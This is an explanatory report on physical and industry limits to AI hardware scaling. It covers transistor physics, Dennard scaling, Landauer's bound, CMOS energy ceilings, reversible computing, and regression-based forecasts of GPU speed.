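# Physical Constraints and Industry Choices in AI Hardware Scaling

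## What is being forecast, and four kinds of limit

AI hardware scaling is the growth in the computing power that developers have for training and running AI systems. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, trillions of times a second for weeks or months, so a forecast of AI progress usually includes a forecast of hardware. The hardware forecast covers how fast each chip will be, how many chips factories will make, how much buyers will spend on them, and how long the chips will run on one job. Physics limits some of this, but much of the rest depends on decisions by a fairly small number of companies and governments, and it's easy to confuse the two.

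The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A training run's total computation is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

### How a chip turns transistors into FLOP/s

A processor begins as a die, a rectangle cut from a silicon wafer, with billions of transistors on it. A transistor is a switch that a small voltage opens or closes. Designers wire transistors into arithmetic units, circuits that multiply and add, then copy those units across the die as many times as area and power allow. A clock signal synchronizes them. The chip's peak speed is the number of arithmetic units, times the operations each unit completes per clock tick, times the ticks per second.

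The H100 is a 2022 AI chip designed by NVIDIA, whose white paper describes a die of 814 square millimetres with 80 billion transistors. The version for large servers has 528 "tensor cores", circuits specialised for multiplying grids of numbers and summing the results. Glenn Lockwood's technical notes give its clock speed for low-precision work as 1.83 GHz, or 1.83 billion ticks a second. NVIDIA's preliminary figure for peak speed on 16-bit numbers was 1,000 trillion FLOP/s. To reach that speed, each core has to complete roughly a thousand operations per tick, and the whole chip about half a million, so nearly all of the speed comes from performing operations in parallel.

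The factory contributes the process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as "7 nm" or "4 nm". The nanometre figure no longer measures any one part of the transistor. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and usually lets each one switch with less energy. NVIDIA outsources manufacturing to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains.

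The number format matters as much as the node. A format sets how many bits represent each number. FP32 uses 32, FP16 uses 16 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits doubles the throughput. A "peak FLOP/s" figure therefore means little without the format. The table compares the H100 with Rubin, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026. The H100 figures come from the white paper. The Rubin figures are NVIDIA's published totals for a data centre with 40,000 of the chips, divided by 40,000.

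| Number format | H100, petaFLOP/s | Rubin, petaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 4 |
| 8-bit | 2 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit, training | none | 35 |
| 4-bit, running a finished model | none | 50 |

A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations a second. Over four years, the gain between the two chips is fourfold at 16 bits, but twenty-five-fold if each chip's best figure is used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes the 50 petaFLOP/s figure as "sparse", meaning it assumes the chip can skip some of the arithmetic. At the launch, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reported a fivefold gain in 4-bit speed over the previous generation, Blackwell. Growth from using fewer bits is running out because, according to Epoch AI, there is little or no room to go below the 8 or 4 bits now in common use.

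A processor's arithmetic units need a steady supply of data from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor and linked to it by many short connections. The H100 has five such stacks, and Lockwood tentatively puts their combined bandwidth at 3.35 terabytes a second. To sustain its peak 16-bit speed, the chip therefore has to perform about 300 operations for every byte it fetches. If it performs fewer, it sits idle part of the time.

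Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks in one unit. TSMC's main version is CoWoS. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* describes how it mounts the H100's die and memory on an interposer, a shared base that carries the wiring between them. Packaging can also join processors to each other. NVIDIA builds Rubin from two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, to fit 336 billion transistors in a single package.

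### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It began as a claim about cost in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (1965), an article in the magazine Electronics by Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor. Putting more components on one circuit lowers the cost per component by spreading the fixed costs, until defects ruin so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore noted that this number had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, the projection came from a line through five data points. In 1975 Moore revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

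It matters which version of Moore's law a forecaster means, regardless of whether time, accumulated production or research effort drives the trend. According to an essay published in the magazine Asterisk in about 2023, transistor counts had kept rising, but the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, based on figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies. Moore's original criterion took cost into account, so by that measure the law had already stalled.

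The companion regularity, Dennard scaling, concerned heat. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) analysed what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by some factor κ and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. The current and the switching time both fall by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses 1/κ² of the power. It also takes up 1/κ² of the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same even though more transistors fit in that area. The group built devices at two scales, a factor of five apart, and their measurements agreed closely with the theory.

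The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that, with κ at about 1.4 per generation, each new node gave the industry twice as many transistors and a clock 1.4 times as fast for the same power.

Dennard's group had already found the flaw. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on:

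leakage ∝ exp(−qV/αkT)

Here V is the threshold voltage, q the charge of an electron, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, and α a number somewhat above 1. Engineers can lower V, but they can't readily lower T in a machine that has to work at room temperature. According to the National Research Council, leakage rises tenfold for each 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Thresholds started out near 800 millivolts, where leakage was too small to matter. Lowering one to 300 millivolts multiplies the leakage by a hundred thousand. By the 90 nm node, in the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of the chip's power, and designers largely stopped lowering the voltage.

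Once voltage stopped falling, shrinking transistors no longer kept a chip's power constant. The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so at a fixed voltage it falls by a factor of κ per generation instead of κ³. Each generation has twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often and using 1/1.4 as much energy per switch, which doubles the total power. Chip designers couldn't remove that much heat cheaply, so they held the clock speed roughly constant; Asterisk dates the plateau to 2004. Leakage didn't prevent manufacturers from making transistors smaller, so transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to add processor cores that work in parallel. AI chips are an extreme case of this parallel design.

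Physics is only part of the explanation. The National Research Council also shows that clock speeds in the 1990s rose faster than transistors improved, because designers divided the work into shorter and shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its i486 would have been if built in the same technology, and used 23 times the power. Partly for competitive reasons, the industry reached its heat limit early, which made the problem of leakage more severe than it would otherwise have been.

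### The compute identity

What an AI developer gets out of all this hardware follows from one multiplication, which Asterisk gives in nearly this form:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × running time

Utilization, the share of peak performance that chips achieve, is below 100 percent because chips wait for memory and for each other. Asterisk puts it at 30 to 75 percent at best. For example, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

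The number of chips can't exceed the developer's chip budget divided by the price per chip, or the number the supply chain can make and deliver. At $34,000 each, Epoch AI's release price for the H100, the 100,000 chips in the example cost $3.4 billion. If money is the tighter limit, the most relevant hardware measure is price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar. A more expensive chip can then be better value. The H100 cost six times as much as NVIDIA's 2016 P100 but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. If supply is the tighter limit, extra money mostly raises prices until suppliers build more capacity.

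Because the terms multiply, so do their growth factors. Twice as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast, give 3.2 times the compute if nothing else changes. Growth accounting uses the same equation to split past growth into the share due to each term, but it can't show why a term grew.

### Four kinds of limit

A *physical ceiling* follows from physical law, given stated assumptions about the kind of device. For example, the leakage formula implies that a transistor at room temperature needs about 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, even with α at its ideal value of 1. Better manufacturing can't lower that figure, and the National Research Council notes that graphene or nanotube transistors would have the same problem because they also work by raising and lowering an energy barrier. Devices that work differently, such as tunnelling transistors or tiny mechanical relays, could avoid this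 limit, so any statement of the ceiling should include the assumption about the device.

A *technology limit* applies to one design or manufacturing method, and another method could exceed it. For example, a die can be no larger than the area a lithography machine can print at once, but Rubin gets around this limit by combining two dies in one package. People often mistake such limits for physical ones. In 2011, the National Research Council called 130 watts "the physical limit for air cooling" of a processor, but the H100 draws up to 700 watts.

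Existing factories, tools and power plants set a *capacity limit*, which investment can raise after a delay. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025. More memory plants would ease this constraint, but each takes longer than a quarter to build.

The remaining kind of limit is an *industry decision*, a choice by designers, manufacturers, buyers or governments about what to build, fund, buy or permit. For example, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restriction reduces the computing power that Chinese developers have, even though the chips exist and there are willing buyers.

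All four kinds of limit can apply to a single quantity, such as the total computing speed of the world's AI chips. Over the next few months, the supply of memory may limit it. Over a few years, it depends on what buyers order, which plants manufacturers pay for and which exports governments allow. Further out, it depends on how many transistors lithography can print and how much heat engineers can remove from a package. Later still, the minimum energy of a switching event may become the main limit. These kinds of limit also overlap, since a shortage this year is partly the result of what manufacturers chose not to build some years ago.

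### Ceilings, rates and dates

Suppose a physicist shows that chips of some kind can never be more than 1,000 times as efficient as today's. That is a ceiling. It becomes a date only after somebody adds a growth rate:

years to the ceiling = ln(headroom) / ln(yearly growth factor)

At growth of 1.6 times a year, the industry would reach the ceiling in about 15 years, and at 1.3 times a year in about 26. If research budgets run out first, it would never get there. Even a large error in the estimated ceiling has a modest effect on the date. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the industry would reach it only five years later at the faster rate.

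A ceiling can therefore fairly be called "near-certain" even when the date attached to it cannot. The ceiling depends on physical law and an assumption about the device, while the date also depends on decades of spending, engineering and luck. In 2011 the National Research Council forecast that power consumption would limit the growth of computing performance "within a decade". Its account of leakage has held up, and power did become a central problem, with an AI chip now drawing around 1,000 watts. Yet according to Epoch AI, the performance of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015, helped by shorter number formats and by the specialised circuits that the council had recommended.

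The usual way to keep these parts separate is to make a conditional forecast, such as that if spending grows at this rate and chips improve at that one, training compute will reach a certain level by a certain year. An essay in Asterisk is a useful example, partly because its forecast went wrong. It assumed that memory bandwidth would keep growing at its historical rate, 30-fold in twenty years, and that developers would let the time lost to memory traffic no more than double. Under those assumptions, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI has since released a model called GPT-5, but the name is weak evidence about compute. Bandwidth is better evidence. At the assumed rate it would have doubled in four years, but it rose more than sixfold between the H100 and Rubin, which has 22 terabytes a second according to Tom's Hardware.

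The arithmetic from premise to conclusion may have been sound, and a reader can see which premise failed. They couldn't have done so from a bare "GPT-5 in 2040". But a conditional forecast doesn't include the probability that its condition will hold, and for spending or factory construction, whether it will hold is usually the larger part of the uncertainty.

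## Ceilings calculated from physics

Most physical ceilings on computing concern energy. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, and engineers can remove only so much heat from a package, which limits the power the chip can draw. Its maximum speed is that power limit, in watts, times the number of operations it performs per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Published estimates of how much this efficiency can improve range from about tenfold to several millionfold, depending on the kind of device assumed.

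### Landauer's bound

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. Before the erasure the bit may be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is a 0 whatever it was. The device has half as many possible states as before, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to take up at least that much, and at temperature T this means heat of kT ln 2. At 300 K, a warm room, the bound is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

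Landauer's bound covers only operations that lose information. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. A NOT gate loses no information, so the bound sets no minimum energy for it. Cooling the chip lowers the bound, but a refrigerator that pumps the heat back into a warm room uses at least as much energy as the cold chip saves. The bound also assumes infinitely slow operation, as Potapov (2026) points out in *The Finite-Time Exergy Limit of Computation*, so a computer that has to finish by a deadline will use more energy than the bound.

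One joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, but *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cautions against reading this limit as FLOP per joule, because a single floating-point operation changes many bits.

### Why real chips sit far above the bound

Almost all processors today use CMOS, a transistor technology that represents a 1 or a 0 by the presence or absence of electric charge. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that switching a CMOS gate once takes roughly a thousand to a million times as much energy as Landauer's bound.

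Part of the excess is needed for reliability. Heat keeps electrons in random motion, and the chance that a random kick carries one over an energy barrier of height E is about exp(−E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, the chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. Counting one chance per transistor per clock tick, an H100 has about 1.5 × 10²⁰ chances of a thermal error each second. In this simple model, a barrier of 46 kT would still allow one error a second. Reducing that to one a year takes about 64 kT, some 90 times Landauer's bound. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) likewise allows one to two orders of magnitude for reliability.

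A working logic gate also has to charge much more than one barrier, because it drives several other gates through wires and its layout adds unwanted capacitance. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, a talk from Sandia National Laboratories (Frank and Edwards, 2023), puts this overhead at a factor of 30 to 40. It also cites the industry's roadmap, on which the typical minimum energy of a logic signal levels off around 2030 at about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules), still 70,000 times Landauer's bound.

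Wires also dissipate energy, because a wire next to other wires acts as a capacitor. Charging it to voltage V and then discharging it turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is its capacitance. On-chip wires have about 2 picofarads of capacitance per centimetre. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging that much wire dissipates about 8,000 times Landauer's bound, and a wire one millimetre long dissipates about 34 million times the bound. In their survey of published figures, a 16-bit operation uses around 150 femtojoules, sending one bit across a chip uses 600, and fetching one bit from ordinary memory uses about 5,000.

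Smaller transistors don't solve the problem of wire energy, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on its thickness. Ho and colleagues found that this capacitance stayed at 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, while the total length of wire on a chip kept growing. Markov estimates that wires, including the amplifiers along them, use 30 to 60 percent of the energy. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the share at up to half.

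### The ceiling for CMOS

Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound on FLOP per joule for CMOS processors, accurate to about an order of magnitude. Earlier estimates had mostly counted the energy of switching transistors and neglected the wires, so they worked out each cost separately and added them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term in the energy per FLOP is the energy Q of one transistor switch times the number of switches N that a FLOP needs. The second is the capacitance per unit of wire length, times the average wire length, times the number of wires charged, times the voltage squared. The calculation uses 4-bit operations, which AI workloads can tolerate and which give the most optimistic bound.

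| Quantity | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 | a 4-bit multiplier, with and without overhead |
| Wire capacitance, C | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | today's value, and a tenth of it |
| Wire length, L | 12.5 to 190 nm | five times the spacing of future transistors |
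| Wires charged per FLOP, N | 30 to 3,000 | at least one for each switch |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 to 0.6 V | laboratory results and the industry roadmap |

The estimate for the number of switches starts from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. That circuit needs 368 transistors, which the estimate reduces to 300 because designers can usually merge some parts. In a typical circuit, only about a tenth of the transistors switch on a given tick, which gives the lower end of 30. The upper end allows for control circuits and for less idle circuitry. Such overheads are large in the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per tick. Even if only a third of them work on such operations, that is ten times the 4,800 or so in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

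Switching energy rises with the square of the voltage. In theory a transistor can switch at 36 millivolts. But changing the current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, so at 36 the "on" current would be only about four times the "off" current, and Ho and colleagues expect that the necessary error correction would cancel the energy savings. Other researchers put the most energy-efficient voltage near 0.2 volts, because below that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. One group argues for 0.5 volts in practice.

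Leakage current was a major reason Dennard scaling ended, but it barely affects this ceiling. If each transistor leaked 10 nanoamperes, an H100's transistors would waste 520 watts even when idle. In the 2010s, manufacturers adopted FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon. At the leakage measured for one FinFET design, the total would be about 0.01 watts.

To combine the ranges, Ho and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each quantity at random, computes the total, and repeats this many times. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules each. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so one standard deviation covers roughly 10¹⁵ to 2.4 × 10¹⁶. (The paper's summary table has a best case for wires of 1.3 × 10¹⁸, but its own ranges multiply out to ten times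 that, the value it uses when discussing leakage.)

Most of this spread reflects judgments about how far engineers can cut voltage, overhead and wire length, rather than uncertainty about physics. The energy per switch is based on Landauer's bound. The wire term understates energy use because it covers only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out the long ones to memory. Ho and colleagues call the model a first pass.

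The ceiling also applies only to digital processors that represent data by charge, keep memory separate from logic, contain no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, and do not recover the energy of each switching event.

### From a ceiling to a date

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the ceiling must be converted to 16-bit operations for comparison. The work done by a simple multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, just as long multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits. An ideal 16-bit operation should therefore take 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves. In a summary for Epoch AI, Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency could still improve 50- to 1,000-fold, with a 50 percent chance that gains end before about 200-fold.

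A 200-fold gain is about 7.6 doublings. The industry closes the gap in about 23 years if efficiency doubles every 3 years, or in about 12 years if it doubles every 1.57 years.

| Room left | Doubling every 1.57 years | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 9 years | 11 years | 17 years |
| 200 times | 12 years | 15 years | 23 years |
| 1,000 times | 16 years | 20 years | 30 years |

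Counted from the H100's release in 2022, the dates in the middle row run from 2034 to 2045, depending on how fast efficiency improves towards the same ceiling. All of the rates have published support. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 1.57 years, known as Koomey's law, though it also describes the trend as flattening. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 2 years for leading AI chips, and Ho and colleagues cite 2.7 years for computers in general since 2000. All the dates assume that the pace holds until the ceiling is reached. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, instead assumes that progress slows as hardware nears its limits, which would make the dates later.

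Shorter number formats raise a chip's measured efficiency but also widen its gap to the ceiling. Halving the bits only about doubles a real chip's speed, but it quadruples the operations per joule on Ho and colleagues' ideal chip. The H100 is about 200 times below the ceiling at 16 bits and about 400 times below it at 8 bits.

Rubin is a starker example of efficiency gains that come mostly from shorter number formats. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts its power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At the 4-bit speed NVIDIA gives for training, it performs 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule, more than ten times the H100's 16-bit figure. A trend line through those two figures would show over three doublings in four years. At 16 bits, however, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. The 16-bit comparison is probably too harsh, since NVIDIA put most of the added speed into the shorter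 formats, but it shows that most of the apparent progress did not bring the hardware closer to its physical ceiling. The ceiling for 4-bit operations is still about 240 to 310 times Rubin's efficiency.

An efficiency ceiling can be badly wrong if it is quoted without its number format. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules per operation and cites Ho and colleagues among its sources. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and about 3.4 at 16 bits. Rubin, running 4-bit operations at full speed, already uses only 50 to 66 femtojoules per operation, which is below the 100-femtojoule floor.

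A ceiling on efficiency also limits how cheap computing can get, because electricity costs money. So far, electricity is a small part of the total cost. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $30,000 to buy and $3,000 to power for five years. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the CMOS ceiling would limit computing to about 10²² 16-bit operations per dollar even if the chips were free. That is about 2,000 times what a fully used H100 delivers per dollar over five years.

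### Limits that gave way

Markov's review partly examines how engineers have passed several supposed limits. He sorts limits by level, from fundamental physics through materials, devices and circuits to whole systems, and then considers how close each is to practice. A tight limit constrains what engineers can build now or soon, while a loose one is far enough off to ignore.

His best example of an apparent limit that engineers got around comes from lithography, the printing of circuits with light. By Abbe's diffraction limit, light can't be focused to a spot much smaller than its wavelength. The lasers have a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which seemed to rule out features below about 69 nanometres even with the best optics. Manufacturers still used them for the 45, 22 and even 14 nanometre nodes. They lit the masks from an angle and distorted the pattern on each mask so that the blurred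 image came out in the right shape. This was consistent with Abbe's formula, which gives the smallest possible spot of light and doesn't rule out correcting the final pattern in these ways.

The loosest limits come from cosmology and quantum mechanics. Markov cites two such calculations, which would allow Moore's law to continue for another 150 and 600 years, and says they are too loose to limit practical computers. The industry's roadmap at the time projected that Moore's law would end in 10 to 20 years, for economic as well as technical reasons.

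Few limits are tight, and the one Markov singles out concerns distance. Suppose a computation of T steps runs on a grid of processors that exchange signals at a finite speed. In time t, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. A flat chip has about t² processors within that distance, each doing t steps of work, so they finish at most about t³ steps. The computation therefore takes at least about the cube root of T, no matter how many processors are added. A job of 10¹² steps takes at least about 10⁴ units of time. Computations that split into independent pieces are less constrained in practice, but the argument helps explain why communication so often limits the speed of parallel computers.

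Forecasters who overlook limits make the opposite mistake. Markov recalls an early consensus forecast that processors would reach 10 GHz at the 45 nm node, but actual processors at that node reached 3 to 4 GHz.

### Reversible computing, stacking and other devices

Reversible computing attacks the assumption that every switching event throws its energy away. In ordinary CMOS a gate connects abruptly to a fixed voltage, and the charge rushes in through the resistance of the transistor and heats it. Adiabatic switching raises the voltage gradually, so that little voltage drops across the resistance and little heat results. If the ramp lasts a time t that is long compared with RC, the circuit's resistance times its capacitance, the loss per charging is about

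(RC / t) × CV²

Doubling the switching time halves the energy loss, until leakage dominates. A resonant circuit recovers and reuses the rest of the energy. To avoid sudden losses, the logic must preserve enough information to undo each step. This is also how the method gets around Landauer's bound.

Frank and Edwards modelled this with roadmap data for chips from 2022 to 2037. Their preliminary results show efficiency gains of up to nearly 400 times over conventional CMOS. The gains are largest when each die runs slowly on very little power, so a fast machine would need far more transistors. Sandia had a test chip made in 2020, but the resonators meant to recycle the energy had only been simulated and patented.

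Markov argued that reversible computing does little for a conventional chip because so much of its energy goes into wires, which heat up even though they lose no information. That objection holds for reversible logic on its own, but slow charging also saves energy in wires, and Sandia's circuit simulations included a wiring load. Nobody yet knows whether anyone can build a competitive processor this way, and Ho and colleagues left this approach out because it would require a substantial redesign of the devices.

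Stacking layers of transistors shortens the distances signals must travel. In three dimensions, the number of processors a signal can reach in time t grows as t³, so the minimum time falls from the cube root of T to the fourth root. For the job of 10¹² steps, that means 10³ units of time instead of 10⁴. Markov calls this improvement significant but not dramatic, and it requires an unlimited number of layers. Two or three layers bring more ordinary benefits, such as faster connections to memory.

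Stacking also makes the heat problem worse. In the industry roadmap that Frank and Edwards analyze, efficiency only doubles by 2037 while device density keeps rising. To use all of those devices at full speed, a 700-watt chip would have to dissipate 5,600 watts in the same area. If engineers can't remove that much heat, they have to slow the clock about sevenfold. Adiabatic switching therefore works well with stacking, because slow, cool layers are easier to stack.

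Other candidates store information in electron spin or light instead of charge. Ho and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply to these. Markov didn't expect them to help soon, because conventional chips were still improving faster than the most viable alternatives.

### Far away or within a decade

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) considers whether physical limits matter for AI timelines and concludes that "we are very far from these limits". Two years earlier, Frank and Edwards wrote that efficiency gains in conventional CMOS would soon end. Both claims can be right because they concern different limits.

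Shah and colleagues cite two physical limits on how long Moore's law can continue. One is based on Seth Lloyd's "ultimate laptop", a computer that uses all of its mass and energy to compute, and gives 2250 as the latest possible end date. The other is a bound on all the computation that any civilization could perform in an expanding universe, which would let Moore's law continue for 600 years. Neither limit depends on any assumption about transistors, wires or cooling. Markov had dismissed limits of this sort as too loose to matter.

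Frank and Edwards estimate that the signal energy in a conventional CMOS gate can fall by a factor of about two on the roadmap, and perhaps eight to ten before thermal noise becomes the limit. Ho and colleagues' 200-fold limit applies to the whole chip and also counts gains from better design, so it is compatible with a tenfold limit on the gate if designers find another factor of 20. Frank and Edwards report that the efficiency of leading supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold between 1997 and 2022, with better devices contributing a factor of 200 and better architecture a factor of 208.

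Erdil and Besiroglu, two of the three people who calculated the CMOS ceiling, also hold the more relaxed view of the more distant limits. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they accept that fundamental physics will eventually block economic growth, but consider the limits too far off to prevent AI from accelerating it this century. The distant limits have little bearing on AI timelines. Shah and colleagues can reasonably say that the limits on Lloyd's laptop won't delay anything, but a developer who buys CMOS chips could still run out of efficiency gains in the 2030s. Growth in computing would then depend on more chips and more power, or on a new kind of device.

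*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, estimates that chip technology could improve AI's computing power by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in total if it approached Landauer's bound. The first estimate uses Ho and colleagues' factor of 200. For the second, Forethought assumes that an 8-bit operation has to erase about 10 bits, because it takes in two 8-bit numbers, outputs one, and discards a little more in the process. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or a factor of three million.

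Ten erasures is very few for an 8-bit multiplier, which by Ho and colleagues' scaling has around 1,200 transistors. These make up a few hundred gates, most of which lose information. At 300 erasures the ceiling drops thirtyfold, and a margin for reliability lowers it by another one or two orders of magnitude. That leaves three or four of the original 6.5 orders of magnitude, before counting any energy for wires. To get much closer to Forethought's figure, engineers would have to make nearly all the intermediate steps reversible, and at that point they might pass Landauer's bound, as Forethought acknowledges.

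Forethought calls the piece a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The analysis leaves out human constraints, and Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before any physical limit does.

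## Extrapolating chip trends up to a physical ceiling

The simplest way to estimate when chips will reach a physical ceiling is to fit a trend to past chips and extend it to that ceiling. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu did this in 2022 in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, are highly parallel processors that chipmakers first sold for video games and later adapted for AI. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu forecast that GPUs built from today's kind of transistor will stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per GPU.

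Those figures are peak speeds on 32-bit numbers (FP32) without the tensor cores, so they are well below the speeds that matter for training, but they allow comparison with older GPUs that had no tensor cores. The ceiling comes from a limit on how small transistors can be, not from a limit on energy. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu didn't model heat separately, though some of the size estimates they used account for it.

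### From 21 features to two

The data cover 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 21 features that might predict a GPU's speed. They dropped every feature whose correlation with FLOP/s lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which left 16, and then those that didn't change steadily over time, which left nine. They also wanted each feature to be a cause of speed, so they dropped transistor count, which they saw as a consequence of smaller transistors. Six features remained: the number of cores (here, the small units that do ordinary FP32 arithmetic), the process size in nanometres, the clock speed, and the size, clock speed and bandwidth of the memory.

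To choose among combinations of the six, they used the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises each extra variable. The number of cores alone explains 93.6 percent of the variation in speed. Adding process size brings this to 95.0 percent, and using all six features to 96.8 percent. The pair had the best score, which gave this formula:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.067 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

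Because all the variables are in logarithms, the coefficients work as exponents. Doubling the number of cores multiplies the speed by 1.89, and halving the process size multiplies it by 1.32.

Many GPUs in the dataset had no recorded clock speed, so formulas that include it could be fitted to only about half of the data. Scores from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable, so the selection criterion gives little reason to prefer process size to clock speed.

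### The formula applied to an H200

NVIDIA's H200 is a fair test of the extrapolation because it came out in 2024, after the period the data cover. It has the same processor die as the H100 but more memory. NVIDIA lists 16,896 FP32 cores for that die and calls its manufacturing process "4N", a version of TSMC's 4 nm technology.

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.067 + 0.919 × 4.228 − 0.397 × 0.602 = 13.71

The formula predicts 5.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the H200, 23 percent below the FP32 speed of 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in Epoch AI's hardware table. Some databases list the chip's process as 5 nm, and using that value raises the error to 30 percent. This is a good result for a formula with two inputs that was fitted to chips from earlier years.

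The result is also less impressive than it looks. A GPU core normally does two operations per clock tick, so peak speed is twice the number of cores times the clock speed. For the H200, that is 2 × 16,896 × 1.98 GHz, which matches the published figure exactly. Because the formula already includes the number of cores, process size can explain little besides clock speed. The coefficient of −0.397 probably mostly reflects the higher clock speeds of newer GPUs. Extending the formula from 4 nm down to 1.5 nm raises the speed per core by nearly half, which would put the H200's clock at about 2.9 GHz, an increase that is hard to count on now that Dennard scaling has ended.

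### How much of the growth comes from smaller transistors

In the dataset, the number of cores grew by 29 percent a year and the process size shrank by 14 percent a year. Combined with the coefficients, these trends make GPUs 34 percent faster each year. On a logarithmic scale, process size directly accounts for about a fifth of that growth, and the number of cores accounts for the rest.

More cores need more transistors, so it does not follow that chip design matters four times as much as manufacturing. The transistor count doubled every 2.68 years and the core count every 2.70, so transistors per core hardly changed. Extra transistors can come from smaller transistors or from bigger dies. Epoch AI estimates that average die area roughly doubled in ten years, or 0.1 doublings a year. Transistor counts rose by 0.37 doublings a year, so higher density must account for the other 0.27. If this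 density growth counts as miniaturization, miniaturization accounts for nearly four fifths of the yearly gain in speed.

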